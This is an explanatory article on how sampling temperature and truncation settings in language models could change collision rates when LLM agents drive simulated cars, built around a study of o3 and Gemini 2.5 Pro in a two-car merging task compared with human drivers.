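# Sampling temperature and collision risk in simulations of language-model agents

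## What is sampling temperature, and how does a language model steer a vehicle?

Sampling temperature is a number that controls how random a language model's output is. The model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. At a low temperature, the software almost always picks the most likely piece, and it picks unlikely pieces more often as the temperature rises.

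When a language model drives a simulated car, an unlikely word can lead to an unlikely manoeuvre, whereas in a chatbot the worst result is usually a strange sentence. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) ran two commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, through a merging task at a temperature of 1.0, and warned that a different temperature could change how often the cars collide. Nobody can tell from one setting how big that change would be.

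### From scores to a drawn token

The pieces of text are tokens: a short word, a fragment of a longer one, a digit, a comma. At each step the model computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and temperature comes in at this point. With z_i for the logit of token i and T for the temperature,

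p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula in this form and credit the idea to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The car should now" and only three tokens are possible. "Brake" has a logit of 4, "hold" has 2 and "accelerate" has 0.

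| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| brake | 4 | 98.17% | 86.68% | 75.01% |
| hold | 2 | 1.80% | 11.73% | 19.77% |
| accelerate | 0 | 0.03% | 1.59% | 5.21% |

Dividing by T = 1 changes nothing, so the middle column is the model's own distribution. The tokens keep the same order in every column. Raising T from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the probability of "brake" by about a quarter and increases that of "accelerate" roughly 160-fold, so someone who watched only the usual action, braking, would see a modest change.

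The formula also determines the odds between any two tokens: p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T). If T triples, the new odds are the cube root of the old ones. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a real model, using a prompt that describes a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1 the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, odds of about 76 to 1. At T = 3 the probabilities are 34.4% and 8.1%, odds of about 4 to 1. The six tokens listed in the paper hold practically all of the probability at T = 1, but at T = 3 nearly half of it is on other tokens.

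As T shrinks towards 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. At T = 0.1, the odds against "hold" in the three-token example are about half a billion to one. At exactly T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the token with the largest logit instead of drawing one at random. This is called greedy decoding.

### What truncation removes, and why it changes the meaning of T

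A real vocabulary has a long tail of tokens that make no sense in the context, each with a tiny probability. Holtzman and colleagues blame this "unreliable tail" for the gibberish they got by sampling freely from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Any one bad token is improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they come up often enough to derail a text. Most software can therefore delete part of the tail before the draw and rescale the rest to add up to one. This is truncation, and three rules for it are common:

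- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the likeliest token's.

Top-k with k = 2 removes "accelerate" from the example at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order. With top-p, the number of options kept depends on the temperature. For p = 0.95, top-p keeps only "brake" at T = 0.5, where it has more than 95% of the probability, so sampling becomes greedy. At T = 1 it keeps "brake" and "hold". At T = 1.5 those two add up to only 94.8%, so "accelerate" is kept as well. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 keeps the same options at these three temperatures.

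Under top-p or min-p, a higher temperature both spreads the draw more evenly over the sensible candidates and lets bad candidates past the filter. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual rules for mixing up these two effects. They propose choosing the cut-off from the shape of the logits, so that the same tokens survive at any temperature.

All of this assumed that the software applies temperature before truncation, but some software truncates first. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, notes that truncation comes first by default in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, and that its server applies top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 unless the user changes them. In the three-token example, truncating first means that top-p uses the probabilities in the T = 1 column and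 removes "accelerate" before temperature has any effect. At a nominal temperature of 1.5, the probability of accelerating is therefore 5.2% if temperature is applied first and zero if truncation is.

How much this matters depends on what one measures. La Rosa tested open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Swapping the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Among the models that kept their accuracy as temperature rose, no truncation rule beat plain sampling at those settings. At 1.3, some other models produced text that never reached an answer, and every truncation rule helped them. Truncation therefore seems to matter little for average accuracy at ordinary temperatures. Collision rates are more sensitive, because a token with a 1.6% chance barely affects an accuracy score but could still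 cause a crash.

A temperature is therefore an incomplete description of sampling without the truncation settings. Mohammad and colleagues report a temperature of 1.0 but no top-p or top-k value. "Default temperature" is also incomplete, because defaults differ. La Rosa found 0.6 in the configuration file of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 in llama.cpp and 1.0 in the programming interfaces (APIs) of OpenAI and Anthropic, while the French company Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its models.

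Many recent commercial models do not let the experimenter set T. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0 and warned of looping or worse answers below that. Google's newer Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and later models will reject requests that contain them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same three parameters among the things that can trigger an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the o1, o3, o4 and GPT-5 families do not accept a temperature. One of the two models in the merging study is o3. Another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off as an exception. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment at several temperatures may have to use an open-weight model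 or an older commercial one.

### The loop that turns text into driving

A language model can control a vehicle only through a program that describes the situation in words, asks the model what to do, turns the answer into numbers, and repeats the process a moment later. The merging study uses a simple version of this loop. Two cars approach a point where their lanes join. Neither has the right of way, and neither can steer. A separate copy of the same model controls each car.

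Once per simulated second, the program writes a prompt for each copy of the model. The prompt gives the car's speed, the other car's speed, the distance between them and the distance to the merge point. It also includes two seconds of history, any unused part of the previous plan, and instructions such as "avoid collisions" and "drive like a human". The model outputs a decision to merge first or to yield, two or three sentences of explanation, and a list of 20 numbers between −1 and 1.

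The program multiplies each number by 2.5 to get an acceleration in metres per second squared. Each acceleration applies for 0.2 seconds, so the list of 20 numbers is a plan for the next four seconds. The car carries out only the first five entries, which take one second. Then the program writes a new prompt with the new positions and speeds, and the model plans again. Engineers call this pattern a receding horizon. If a reply is malformed, for example because it has 19 numbers or an entry of 1.3, the car uses its most recent valid plan.

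Temperature affects the choice of every token in a reply: the word that decides which car goes first, the explanation, and the digits of the accelerations. The simulation samples accelerations only indirectly, through these tokens. How a sampled token affects the car depends on its place in the reply.

The simulation is also a closed loop, so each action changes what the controller sees next. In an open-loop test, a model predicts what happens next in a recording, and a bad prediction lowers its score slightly but doesn't change later inputs. Here, one second of odd acceleration shrinks the gap between the cars, and both cars' next prompts include the smaller gap. The error may then grow, or the next call may correct it by braking. Researchers therefore can't work out a crash rate from the token probabilities and have to run the simulation and count crashes.

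### Driving a machine, or standing in for a person

The same loop serves two purposes that call for different behaviour. One is to control an actual system, such as a car or a delivery robot. Any collision is then a failure, so if a temperature of 0.2 leads to fewer collisions than a temperature of 1.0, the engineer should use 0.2.

The other purpose is to imitate people. Companies test automated vehicles in simulated traffic, which needs simulated human drivers. Testers also want a model of human driving to compare with the vehicle's own behaviour. Mohammad and colleagues say that this is their aim and that they are not proposing a controller for automated vehicles. Zero collisions is the wrong target for a model of human driving, because the people in their comparison data crashed in 2.83% of trials. If the simulated drivers are too careful, the vehicle under test never meets the bad merges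 that people would force on it, and it appears safer than it is.

*Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses language models as substitutes for human research subjects in general, and makes it a central requirement that the simulated people vary as much as real ones. Models often fail at this. In one game from the paper, each player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for landing exactly one below the opponent. Language models answered 19 or 20 almost every time. Human answers were far more spread out, with a median of 17.

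Raising the temperature would spread the answers out, but human variety has structure that random draws lack. A timid driver tends to be timid for the whole trip, whereas sampling makes a new random draw at every token. A high temperature could plausibly give the right amount of variation overall and still produce drivers who are timid one second and reckless the next.

### Collision rate and tail risk

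A trial is one complete simulated run, which ends in a collision, a finish or a timeout. The collision rate p(T) is the probability that a trial ends in a collision when the sampling temperature is T. It can also depend on the model, prompt, truncation setting and set of scenarios. For example, the merging study uses 11 combinations of starting speeds and positions. If a controller crashed in half its trials with one combination and never with the other ten, its collision rate would be about 4.5%, given equal numbers of trials for each. Without that one combination, the rate would be zero at the same temperature.

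Tail risk is the probability and severity of rare bad outcomes. It is broader than the collision rate, which measures only probability because it counts a bump at walking pace and a crash at motorway speed equally.

The average gap between the cars when the first one reaches the merge point is not enough to measure collision risk. It would be a convenient measure because every trial provides a gap, while crashes are rare and simulations cost money. As an example, two hypothetical controllers each run for 1,000 trials, and a collision counts as a gap of zero.

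| | Controller A | Controller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials with a 5 m gap | 500 | 160 |
| Trials with a 4 m gap | 0 | 800 |
| Trials with a 3 m gap | 500 | 0 |
| Collisions | 0 | 40 |
| Average gap | 4 m | 4 m |
| Collision rate | 0% | 4% |

The averages are identical, and B even looks like the steadier driver in the 96% of trials without a collision. If the analyst leaves collisions out of the average, as Mohammad and colleagues do for their gap measure, B's average rises to 4.17 m, and the controller that crashes appears to be the more careful of the two.

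Two controllers can leave the same average gap but crash at very different rates if one's gaps vary more than the other's. Suppose that the gap a controller is heading for varies from trial to trial along a bell curve centred on 4 m, and that the cars collide whenever it would be below zero. With a standard deviation of 1 m, about 3 trials in 100,000 end in a crash. With 2 m, about 2,300 in 100,000 do, some 700 times as many. Real gaps need not follow a bell curve, so the factor of 700 is only an illustration, but a setting that makes behaviour more variable can clearly cause many more crashes without changing the average gap. In the merging study, Gemini 2.5 Pro left almost exactly the same average gap as the human drivers but crashed about nine times as often.

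## What did the merging study find at a temperature of 1.0?

In 110 trials at a temperature of 1.0, the cars o3 controlled never collided. With the same prompt and starting conditions, the cars Gemini 2.5 Pro controlled collided 28 times. The human drivers Mohammad and colleagues used for comparison also collided 28 times, but in 990 trials.

### The human drivers

The human data come from an earlier experiment at the same university, in Delft. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, put 18 volunteers into nine fixed pairs. Each volunteer saw the road from above on a screen and controlled one car with a gas pedal and a brake pedal. The two drivers sat in the same room, but a partition and headphones with music kept them from communicating except through the movement of their cars.

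Both cars first went through a 50 m tunnel at a fixed speed so the drivers could see how fast each was going. The drivers then had control for the 50 m before the merge point, or about five seconds at 10 m/s.

Each of the 11 starting conditions combined a projected headway with a pair of starting speeds. The projected headway is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both cars kept their starting speeds, and it was 0, 2 or 4 m. Either both cars started at 10 m/s, or one started at 9.6 m/s and the other at 10.4 m/s. The cars were 4.5 m long, so they would collide in every condition unless at least one of them changed speed.

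A collision is physically easy to avoid. Suppose the cars are level and one brakes at 2.5 m/s² for the first second while the other keeps going at 10 m/s. The braking car will be about 11 m behind when the other reaches the merge point. But neither driver knows which of them should brake, and if both brake equally, the cars stay level.

Siebinga and colleagues told the drivers to keep their starting speed but prevent a collision. After a collision, the pair had to wait 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial. Each pair drove every condition ten times. Every condition had at least one collision in its 90 trials, and the highest count was five, when neither car had an advantage.

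The resulting rate of 2.83% is not the crash rate of ordinary motorists. The merging study grew out of Mooi's master's thesis, *Are base Large Language Models good human driver models?* (2026). Mooi notes that drivers on real roads leave gaps of about 10 m at similar speeds, compared with 3.85 m in the simulator, and suspects that the volunteers took more risks because nobody could get hurt. However, unlike the language models, which started every trial afresh, each pair of volunteers met 110 times and could learn each other's habits, which may have prevented some collisions.

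### What could vary between the models' trials

Mohammad and colleagues ran each condition ten times per model. All ten repetitions started identically, and the simulator gave the models exact positions and speeds, so any differences in outcome came almost entirely from the random sampling of tokens, which temperature controls. The human trials also varied because the nine pairs drove differently and each driver's use of the pedal changed from trial to trial.

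Each car was queried once per second and got about five replies before the merge point, so the outcome of a trial depended on roughly ten replies. An invalid reply didn't end the trial or count as a failure. The car kept following its last valid plan, which was based on a situation at least a second old. The paper doesn't report how many replies were invalid, so some of the collisions may have come from outdated plans rather than bad new ones.

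### Collisions and gaps

| | Human drivers | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 990 | 110 | 110 |
| Collisions | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Collision rate | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Typical deviation from starting speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Both drivers changed speed by a typical 0.5 m/s or more | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

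The averages for gap and speed leave out collisions, and for o3 also one trial that didn't finish.

With o3, the cars left more than twice the human gap, and in nearly every trial both cars changed speed to create it. The prompt told the models to keep their distance and take no risks, an instruction the volunteers didn't get, but this does not seem to explain the larger gap. When Mohammad and colleagues removed that line, o3's average gap was 9.42 m, slightly larger than before. Mooi suggests that o3 may be closer to real-road driving than the volunteers were, given the 10 m gaps that motorists leave.

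Gemini 2.5 Pro's average gap matches the human average less precisely than the table suggests. Mooi reports an average of 3.97 m for what appear to be the same Gemini trials, and the human average is 4.5 m in another analysis of the human data.

Mohammad and colleagues don't explain Gemini's 28 collisions or break them down by starting condition, so the 25.45% collision rate is hard to interpret. Gemini might fail occasionally in every condition, as the volunteers did, or nearly every time in three of the 11.

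The 4.5 m figure comes from *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour from input signals* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), which presents a conventional driver model built for this task. Each simulated driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will go, and it replans when the collision risk it perceives crosses its own threshold. The model collided in 29 of 990 trials, compared with 28 for the humans. It had a large advantage over o3 and Gemini because the researchers fitted its thresholds to these same 18 people, while o3 and Gemini had no fitting. Still, a simulated driver can evidently reproduce both the human gap and the human collision rate in this task.

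### Who goes first

Mohammad and colleagues also looked at whether the models respond to the starting conditions as people do. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the left car's odds of merging first change with its projected headway and speed advantage.

In all three groups, a car with a projected lead is more likely to go first. Each extra metre of lead multiplies the odds of going first by about 3 for the humans and o3, and by about 1.6 for Gemini.

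The effect of speed differed between the groups. For the volunteers, being 0.8 m/s faster at the same projected headway divided a car's odds of going first by about 14. A faster car has to start further back to arrive at the same moment as a slower one, and people tend to let the car in front go first. With Gemini, the same speed advantage multiplied the odds by about 5.5. The estimate for o3 is in the same direction as the volunteers', but it is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

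Mohammad and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to weigh distance and speed together from a text description, though they also mention biases in the training data. Mooi's explanation is that people judge speed by watching continuous motion, while the models receive exact distances and calculate with them.

According to the paper's second regression, the size of the gap grows with projected headway for humans and both models, and the difference in speed has no detectable effect. This result is less certain, because Mooi analysed the same human data with a somewhat different regression and found an effect of speed but none of headway.

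### What happened when parts of the prompt were missing

The researchers then ran an ablation study, removing one part of the prompt at a time and repeating the task, still at a temperature of 1.0. The study shows how much the collision rate can change at a fixed temperature.

| Part removed | o3: collisions | o3: gap | Gemini: collisions | Gemini: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (baseline) | 0% | 9.28 m | 25.45% | 3.84 m |
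| Recent speeds and accelerations | 2.73% | 9.29 m | 38.18% | 4.82 m |
| Previous plan | 2.73% | 10.63 m | 16.36% | 5.14 m |
| "Avoid collisions" | 3.64% | 9.06 m | 30.91% | 3.68 m |
| "Be human-like" | 1.82% | 9.47 m | 14.55% | 4.39 m |
| "Keep your distance, take no risks" | 0.91% | 9.42 m | 26.36% | 3.63 m |
| "Reassess the situation" | 0.91% | 9.62 m | 27.27% | 3.58 m |
| Choosing to merge or yield before planning | 0.91% | 9.57 m | 38.18% | 3.72 m |

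(The instructions in quotation marks are paraphrases.)

Gemini's collision rate ranged from 14.55% to 38.18%, depending on a few lines of text. Removing the recent history increased its average gap by a metre, which would suggest greater safety, but also made its collision rate one and a half times as high.

Removing the previous plan made Gemini collide less often and o3 more often. Mohammad and colleagues also scored each version on five patterns of human behaviour, such as the effect of headway on who goes first. The same change raised o3's score from four out of five to five and lowered Gemini's from four to two. The researchers conclude that a prompt developed for one model doesn't carry over to another.

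Mooi's earlier work on the prompt supports this. He tested the prompt's components on a third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose collision rate ranged from 39.1% to 99.1% depending on the version of the prompt. The worst version added a target speed to a bare description of the scene. With that prompt, the cars barely changed speed, which guarantees a collision in this task.

The number of trials behind the ablation table is uncertain. Mohammad and colleagues write that each ablation had 55 trials, five per condition. But the table includes a collision rate of 0.91%, which is impossible with 55 trials because a single collision would give 1.82%. A rate of 0.91% is one collision in 110 trials, and 2.73% is three in 110. Given the other figures in the same row, seven of the 14 ablation results fit only 110 trials, and the other seven fit either 55 or 110.

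Most likely, the team ran more trials for some versions and left the old number in the text. For Gemini without the human-likeness instruction, Mooi reported a collision rate of 10.9% in January 2026, which is 6 in 55. The figure in the April paper is 14.55%, which fits 16 in 110. If the team added 55 trials to the first 55, the first batch had 6 collisions and the second had 10, and the two batches differed only in their random draws.

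Differences of that size are a reason not to read much into the o3 column. Mohammad and colleagues attribute the largest increases to the loss of the recent history and of the previous plan, but the rate was even higher without the instruction to avoid collisions. Each of o3's ablation results rests on one to four collisions, too few to rank the prompts. The difference between Gemini's highest and lowest rates is large enough that it is probably not due to chance.

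### Which findings depend on the temperature

Mohammad and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1.0 to keep randomness constant across models, conditions and prompts. Because another value could change the collision rates, they describe their findings as conditional on 1.0 and leave "a systematic sweep" of temperatures to future work. They don't seem to have published one as of early December 2026.

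Fixing the temperature was sensible for comparing prompts, and o3 may not have allowed any other value. But it doesn't make two models equally random, because each samples from its own distribution at T = 1, and one distribution can be much more concentrated than the other. The difference between 0% and 25.45% could come partly from how often each model produces an unlikely reply at T = 1, and partly from how well it drives when it gives its most likely reply. Trials at a single temperature can't separate these two effects.

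The study has no data at other temperatures, so any claim about which findings would hold there is an inference. The collision rates seem the most likely to change. o3 had no collisions, so its rate could only stay the same or rise. Gemini's rate could rise or fall. If its collisions come from occasional strange replies, a lower temperature should prevent some of them. But when the cars start level and at equal speed, both copies of the model receive the same information, and only randomness can make one yield while the other goes, so a lower temperature could cause more collisions.

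The direction of the headway effect is probably less sensitive to temperature. If the choice came down to one token, M for merge or Y for yield, the log-odds of merging would be (z_M − z_Y) / T, so changing the temperature would rescale the effect of headway without reversing it. o3's regression coefficient for headway, which is 1.11 per metre at T = 1, would be 2.22 at T = 0.5 and 0.74 at T = 1.5. These numbers are only an illustration, because real replies involve many more tokens and the cars renegotiate every second.

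The headway effect also held when the prompt changed. Mohammad and colleagues report one exception, o3 without the instruction to reassess the situation, but this looks like a statistical artefact. In Mooi's analysis of what seem to be the same trials, headway predicted who went first almost perfectly. When a predictor is that accurate, its estimated coefficient grows towards infinity and the standard error becomes huge, which produces a p-value of 1.00 even though the effect is very strong. Mooi therefore counts the effect as present.

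o3's apparent indifference to speed is less secure. In Mooi's tables the estimate is negative, as it is for humans, in the baseline and in all seven ablations. It ranges from −0.57 to −2.00, against −3.30 for the volunteers, and it reaches statistical significance in only three of the eight versions. A weak effect in the human direction would produce this pattern, and a temperature that made the choices less noisy might be enough to make it detectable.

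## How can a change of temperature change the collision rate?

Temperature acts on one token at a time, and the softmax formula gives its exact effect on each choice. A collision depends on many tokens, several replies and the movements of two cars. The effect of temperature on the collision rate depends on what kind of mistakes the controller makes, and lowering the temperature can cause either more crashes or fewer.

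### One choice between a safe and an unsafe action

Suppose that a single token decides between a safe action, s, and an unsafe one, u. Because the odds between two tokens are exp((z_u − z_s) / T), they equal the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T:

p_u(T) / p_s(T) = [p_u(1) / p_s(1)]^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, and a temperature of 1.5 raises them to the power 2/3. The calculation doesn't require the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result as dividing the logits by T.

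Suppose the probability p of an unsafe decision is 0.001 at T = 1. If the controller makes 20 independent decisions in a trial, and one unsafe decision is enough to cause a crash, the probability of a crash is 1 − (1 − p)^20.

| T | Unsafe action, per decision | Crash within 20 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 0.0099 | 18% |

Mohammad and colleagues ran 110 trials per model. In that many trials, such a controller would almost certainly not crash at T = 0.5, but would crash about twice at T = 1 and about 20 times at T = 1.5.

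With more than two options, the rule still gives the odds between any pair, but the probability of each option also depends on all the others. A lemma in Mattei and Loureiro's paper implies that a small rise in temperature makes an option more likely exactly when its logit is below the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. The most likely option therefore always loses probability as T rises, and the least likely one always gains. An option in between can gain at first and lose later.

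### Why colder is not always safer

In the example above, the safe action was the most likely one. Suppose that in another situation the unsafe action has a probability of 0.6 at T = 1, perhaps because the model miscalculates how fast a gap is closing. The odds are then 1.5 to 1 in favour of the unsafe action. At T = 0.5 they rise to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. At T = 0.1 the probability is 98%, and greedy decoding always selects the unsafe action. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the probability to 57%, which is still far too high.

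An unsafe action is a slip if the model sampled it when the safe action was more likely, and a misjudgement if the unsafe action was itself the most likely. Lowering the temperature makes slips less likely and misjudgements more likely.

A real controller probably makes both slips and misjudgments. Suppose that at T = 1 the unsafe action has a probability of 0.001 in 99% of situations, where choosing it would be a slip, and 0.6 in the other 1%, where the model misjudges. The overall rate of unsafe decisions is then about 1.00% as T approaches 0, 0.69% at T = 0.5, 0.65% at 0.7, 0.70% at 1 and 1.55% at 1.5. The rate is lowest, about 0.64%, just below T = 0.8. Someone who tested only T = 0.5 and T = 1 would find almost the same rate at both and might conclude that temperature makes no difference.

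The shape of the curve depends on the mix of errors. The table compares this mixed controller with two others. All three have the same rate at T = 1. One makes only slips, with a 0.7% risk in every situation. The other makes only misjudgements, with a 60% probability in about 1.2% of situations and no risk elsewhere.

| T | Slips only | Mixed | Misjudgements only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0% | 1.00% | 1.17% |
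| 0.5 | 0.005% | 0.69% | 0.81% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.65% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 1.5 | 3.54% | 1.55% | 0.66% |

These three controllers make unsafe decisions at the same rate at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 nearly eliminates one controller's errors, barely changes another's and increases the third's. Measuring the rate at a single temperature therefore doesn't show how it changes with temperature or where it is lowest.

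Gemini 2.5 Pro's collision rate of 25.45% is a single point of this kind. The missing breakdown of that rate by starting condition would be a useful clue even without new trials, because misjudgements should cluster in particular conditions.

Mattei and Loureiro make the general point for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. For a single input, a higher temperature always spreads the probabilities more evenly. Averaged over many inputs, the proportions of the categories need not become more even, because averaging doesn't preserve that relationship. A collision rate is also an average over many situations, so there is no mathematical reason for it to consistently rise or fall as temperature increases.

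### Temperature applies to tokens, not to plans

The examples so far treated a decision as one token. A real reply contains many tokens, and the software applies temperature to each in turn, without accounting for the tokens that may follow. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call this "myopic". The alternative is to raise the probability of every complete text to the power 1/T, then rescale once so that the probabilities sum to 1. Doing this exactly is impractical because there are too many possible texts.

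Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that applying temperature token by token is different from applying it to whole texts. The token-by-token method weights a first token by adding up the probabilities of all its continuations and raising the sum to the power 1/T, whereas the whole-text method raises each probability to that power before adding.

One of their examples, adapted to driving, shows the consequence. Suppose a model can produce four plans. One begins with "yield" and has a probability of 0.40. The other three begin with "merge", followed by different speeds, and have a probability of 0.20 each.

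| T | "Yield", temperature per token | "Yield", temperature per plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 57% |
| near 0 | 0% | 100% |

With greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), the agent always merges here, although yielding is twice as likely as any other complete plan. This is because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step rather than the most likely plan overall.

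The two methods differ most early in a text. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), they differ by a factor that accounts for the expected likelihood of future continuations, and this difference disappears at the last token, which has no continuation. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, which one method does at every token and the other does only once. In the merging study, the models had to choose between merging and yielding before they wrote their accelerations, so they chose at a point where the two methods could differ considerably.

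Applying temperature token by token can even make a model's output less varied as T rises. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two tokens. The first is one of two options, with probabilities of 51% and 49%. After the 51% option, the second token is also a nearly even choice, but after the 49% option it is 99% certain. Lowering T makes the model choose the 51% option more often, so the second token is more often a nearly even choice.

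Entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, is one bit for a fair coin toss. In this model it is higher at T = 0.1 (1.55 bits) than at T = 0.5 (1.52 bits). Nobody has shown that such a tiny difference matters in a real language model. But a driving controller could have the same structure. If lowering the temperature makes it reliably choose to compete for the gap, and the outcome of competing is uncertain, its trials could vary more.

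### How a bad token grows or fades

The effect of an unlikely token depends on where it appears. In the merging task, an entry of −0.8 means braking at 2 m/s². If the minus sign is missing, the car accelerates at 2 m/s². The car carries out five entries in the second before its next query, and if all five have the wrong sign, it ends that second 4 m/s faster and 2 m further forward than planned. Writing −0.81 instead of −0.80 changes the acceleration by only 0.025 m/s².

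One wrong sign also makes others more likely. The model computes each token's probabilities from all the tokens before it, and a list that begins with a positive number usually continues with positive numbers.

Temperature also affects how often odd tokens appear in the reasoning that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce before they answer. Suppose this reasoning has 1,000 tokens, and each has a 0.1% chance of being odd at T = 1. The chance of at least one odd token is then 63%. At T = 0.5 it is 0.1%, and at T = 1.5 it is nearly 100%. Models that reason at length often work well at T = 1, so most odd tokens must be harmless, or the model must correct them later. But some are harmful. Karan and Du discuss "pivotal tokens", a few positions that largely determine whether an answer is right, and cite evidence that these correlate with reasoning failures. A misread speed could be a pivotal token if the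 rest of the reasoning relies on it.

The chance to recover from a mistake makes crashes rarer, but it can also make the crash rate more sensitive to temperature. In the merging task, the controller replans every second, so one unsafe decision may not cause a crash. Suppose that a crash takes two unsafe decisions in a row, and that each still has the probabilities from the first table. Over 20 decisions, the risk is 0.002% at T = 1 and 0.18% at T = 1.5. Both risks are far lower than when one unsafe decision was enough, but the higher temperature now multiplies the risk by almost 100 instead of by nine.

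This calculation probably underestimates the absolute risk, because the decisions aren't independent. After one unsafe second the gap is smaller, which leaves fewer safe options. A mistake can also carry over because the next prompt includes the previous plan. Perhaps seeing the old plan led Gemini to repeat its mistakes but kept o3's decisions consistent, which would explain why removing it had opposite effects on their collision rates, but the merging study did not test this.

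High temperatures can also produce replies that the program can't use. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested language models at the most extreme temperatures each one allowed, and had to exclude three models because their output was unintelligible. In the merging study, a reply like that would leave the car following its last valid plan. If that plan was to brake, this could be harmless or even safer than a new random plan. If it was to accelerate, the car would lose a chance to stop. The collision rate would then depend partly on how often the model gives unusable replies, which has little to do with driving skill.

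Some controllers sample several actions before choosing one to carry out. The household robot agent in *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) samples its candidate actions at a high temperature. A second language model scores each candidate from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

This kind of selection can reverse the effect of temperature. In the earlier misjudgement, the unsafe action has a probability of 0.6 at T = 1. If the controller samples five candidates and the scorer always recognises a safe one, the controller acts unsafely only when all five are unsafe. Near T = 0 the candidates are identical, so this happens every time. It happens 16% of the time at T = 0.5, 8% at T = 1 and 6% at T = 1.5. Real scorers make mistakes, which would weaken the benefit.

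A safety filter is conventional software that checks each action the model proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a collision. A perfect filter keeps the collision rate at zero at every temperature, even if the model's proposals get much worse as T rises. The number of replaced actions would show the deterioration.

### Two copies of one model

Lowering the temperature can cause collisions in another way when the same model controls both cars. If the cars start level and at the same speed, only random sampling can make the two copies of the model choose differently. Without it, either both go or both yield, and their next prompts are identical again. The cars stay level until they collide, or both stop and the trial never finishes.

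With sampling, if each copy independently chooses to merge with probability q, one merges and the other yields with probability 2q(1 − q). Suppose a model has q = 0.9 at T = 1, the cars replan five times before the merge point, and the first disagreement determines which car goes first.

| T | Copies differ in one round | Copies differ in at least one of five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0% | 0% |
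| 0.5 | 2.4% | 11% |
| 1 | 18% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 84% |

No temperature can raise the chance above 50% in one round, because 2q(1 − q) is largest when q is one half. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit for any number of agents and options. It holds for every model and prompt, as long as all the agents draw from the same distribution.

They also ran the closest existing test of the argument. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had to collect eight targets in ten steps without communicating. In one version of the task, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in another, only if both agents chose it at the same time. The researchers varied the temperature and whether the prompt gave the agents different names or roles, and ran 150 episodes for each combination.

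| T | Agents must differ, identical prompts | Agents must differ, "leader" and "follower" | Agents must agree, identical prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 11.3% | 99.3% | 100% |

(The percentages are episodes in which the agents collected all eight targets.)

With identical prompts and no sampling, the agents succeeded in one episode out of 150. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased that to 19 episodes, and raising it further to 1.0 didn't help. Giving the agents different role labels worked far better than randomness at any temperature. The agents also had instructions to work out a division of labour from the scene and their roles, so labels alone might help less in another prompt. Without those instructions, the labels "leader" and "follower" produced no successes at T = 0.

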